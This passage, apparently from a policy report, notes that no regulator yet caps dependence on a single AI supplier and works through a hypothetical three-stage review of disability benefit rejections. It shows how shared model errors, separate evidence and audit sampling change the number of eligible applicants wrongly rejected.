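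No government or financial regulator appears to have adopted either measure for AI models. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closest. It requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to assess the risk of depending too much on one of them. It also lets regulators oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. But it sets no maximum share for any supplier and does not require anyone to measure whether firms' AI systems make the same mistakes.

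### One application, three reviewers

To see how much some of these changes might help, suppose a local office decides applications for a disability benefit, an appeals body reviews every rejection, and an auditor checks every rejection the appeals body upholds. Any of the three can approve an application, so an eligible person goes without the benefit only if all three wrongly reject the application.

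The probabilities here are invented. All three reviewers use one model, which wrongly recommends rejecting 5% of eligible applicants. Each reviewer follows wrong advice 80% of the time, deciding separately, and makes no other mistakes. The table compares this arrangement with four alternatives:

| Arrangement | Chance that all three wrongly reject | Per 10,000 eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All three use one model | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 256 |
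| Local official judges before seeing the advice | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 160 |
| Auditor uses a rival supplier's model | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 128 |
| Auditor uses separate evidence | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 32 |
| Auditor uses separate evidence and local official judges first | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 20 |

The second row assumes that judging first lowers the local official's chance of following wrong advice from 80% to 50%. In the third row, the rival model is wrong in half the cases the first model gets wrong, and the auditor follows it 80% of the time. In the last two rows, the auditor ignores the model, examines medical records directly, and misses 10% of wrongful rejections whether or not the model was wrong.

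Giving the auditor separate evidence helps most, cutting joint failures to an eighth, even though it makes the auditor less accurate. With separate evidence, the auditor wrongly rejects 10% of all eligible applicants, compared with 4% (0.05 × 0.8) with the shared model. Joint failures still fall because the auditor's mistakes no longer coincide with the other reviewers' mistakes. The auditor's change remains better than the local official's as long as the auditor misses fewer than half of the cases that mislead the model.

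The ranking also depends on how many cases the auditor checks, and real auditors usually check only a sample. If this auditor checks a tenth of the rejections that reach it, separate evidence leaves 291 joint failures per 10,000, while a human first reading leaves 196. Separate evidence becomes the better choice only if the auditor checks at least about half of those rejections.

An auditor who can overturn rejections will also approve some people who do not qualify, and the table does not count those errors. It also leaves out what an auditor can learn from a small sample. For every 10,000 eligible applicants, 320 wrongful rejections reach the auditor. A one-in-ten sample would include 32 of them, and the auditor would catch about 29. If many of those people had the same rare illness, the state could correct the model and reopen similar cases.
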